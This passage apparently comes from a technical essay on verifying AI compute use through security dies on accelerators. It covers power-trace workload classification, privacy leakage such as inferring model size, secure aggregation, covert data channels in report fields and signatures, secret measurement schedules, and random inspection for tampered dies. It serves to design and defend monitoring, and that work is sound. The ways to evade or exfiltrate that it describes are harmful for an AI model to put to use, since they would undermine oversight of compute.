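| 500 samples a second | Layers during training | Not tested |
| 20,000 samples a second | Layers during text generation | Not tested |
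| 38,000 samples a second | Layers during both | Lowest rate in the cable-probe study |

The cable-probe classifier might work at lower sampling rates, since the clearest differences between training phases were below 200 Hz. But even 500 samples a second could reveal layers during training. So slower sampling alone is unlikely to protect the operator and still allow this kind of classification.

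Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses once-a-second readings and has no access to weights, training data or software settings. They call the readings privacy-preserving for this reason, which is a reasonable description of the classifier's inputs, but an observer might still infer secrets from the readings. Memory use, for example, roughly indicates a model's size.

### Releasing only summaries

Calculating the classifier's features inside the security die would protect secrets as well as reduce the data sent out. The die would hold the 190,000 measurements of current from each five-second window, about 380 kilobytes, only until it had produced a score, and then overwrite them. Every five minutes, it would combine the scores and sign a report.

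Not keeping recordings protects the operator, but if researchers later discovered a new disguise, the verifier could not search old recordings for it. The die might instead keep encrypted features for a few months. The operator and the verifier would each hold one key, so neither could read the features alone, and they would have to agree on when to open them.

Even short reports would reveal when an operator trained, how many accelerators it used and how busy they were. They could also reveal the approximate size of a model. In the earlier example with 64 A100s, each training step took 6.3 seconds at 40% of peak. An outsider with the reports could estimate:

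- Operations per step: 64 × 312 trillion × 0.4 × 6.3 ≈ 5 × 10^16
- Weights × tokens per step: 5 × 10^16 ÷ 6 ≈ 8.4 × 10^15
- Weights, if each step used a million tokens: about 8.4 billion

The model in the example had 8 billion weights. A real estimate would be less accurate, because whoever made it would know less about the operations and the batch size, but it might still interest a competitor.

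Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, could hide some of this. Each pair of dies shares a secret random number, which one die adds to its energy total and the other subtracts. These numbers cancel when the verifier adds all the reports, so it learns the fleet's total but not the total for any one package. But the verifier could not then find unusual packages or sort packages into runs. The parties might use this method for routine totals and reveal individual reports only during an investigation.

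### Checking the limit from both sides

The operator has to be sure that a die releases nothing beyond the agreed summary. This is difficult because a compromised die could hide data in the values themselves, for example in the last digits of an energy total. The energy total, class score and cadence take up 12 bytes of the 100-byte report. Over a year, 100,000 packages would send 126 gigabytes in these fields. A model with 72 billion 16-bit weights takes up 144 gigabytes, so these fields could carry most of it if the dies could read the weights. A die on the data path might be able to read them, while one with only a power sensor would have to infer them from its measurements.

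Shorter and less frequent reports would reduce this risk. Four bytes an hour from each package would come to 3.5 gigabytes a year for the fleet. The operator could also route all reports through its own computer, which would block any in the wrong format. Rounding each energy total to the accuracy of the operator's own meter would reduce the amount of hidden data it could carry. Signatures could also carry hidden data, because many signature methods allow several valid signatures for one message, and a die could encode data in its choice among them. A method with only one valid signature per message would prevent this.

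The LessWrong post *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* also proposes a secret measurement schedule. This makes checking harder for the operator, who could confirm what kind of data a die may release but not which periods it will analyse. The verifier could address this by giving the operator a cryptographic fingerprint of the schedule in advance and revealing the schedule afterwards. The operator could then check that the two matched, which would show that the verifier had not changed the schedule.

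The verifier must be sure that the installed dies match the approved design. If an operator altered the security dies in 1% of 100,000 A100-class packages, the affected packages could perform about 10^25 unreported operations a year. Inspecting 300 dies chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered die, provided the inspectors could recognise the alteration. A thorough inspection might destroy the package.
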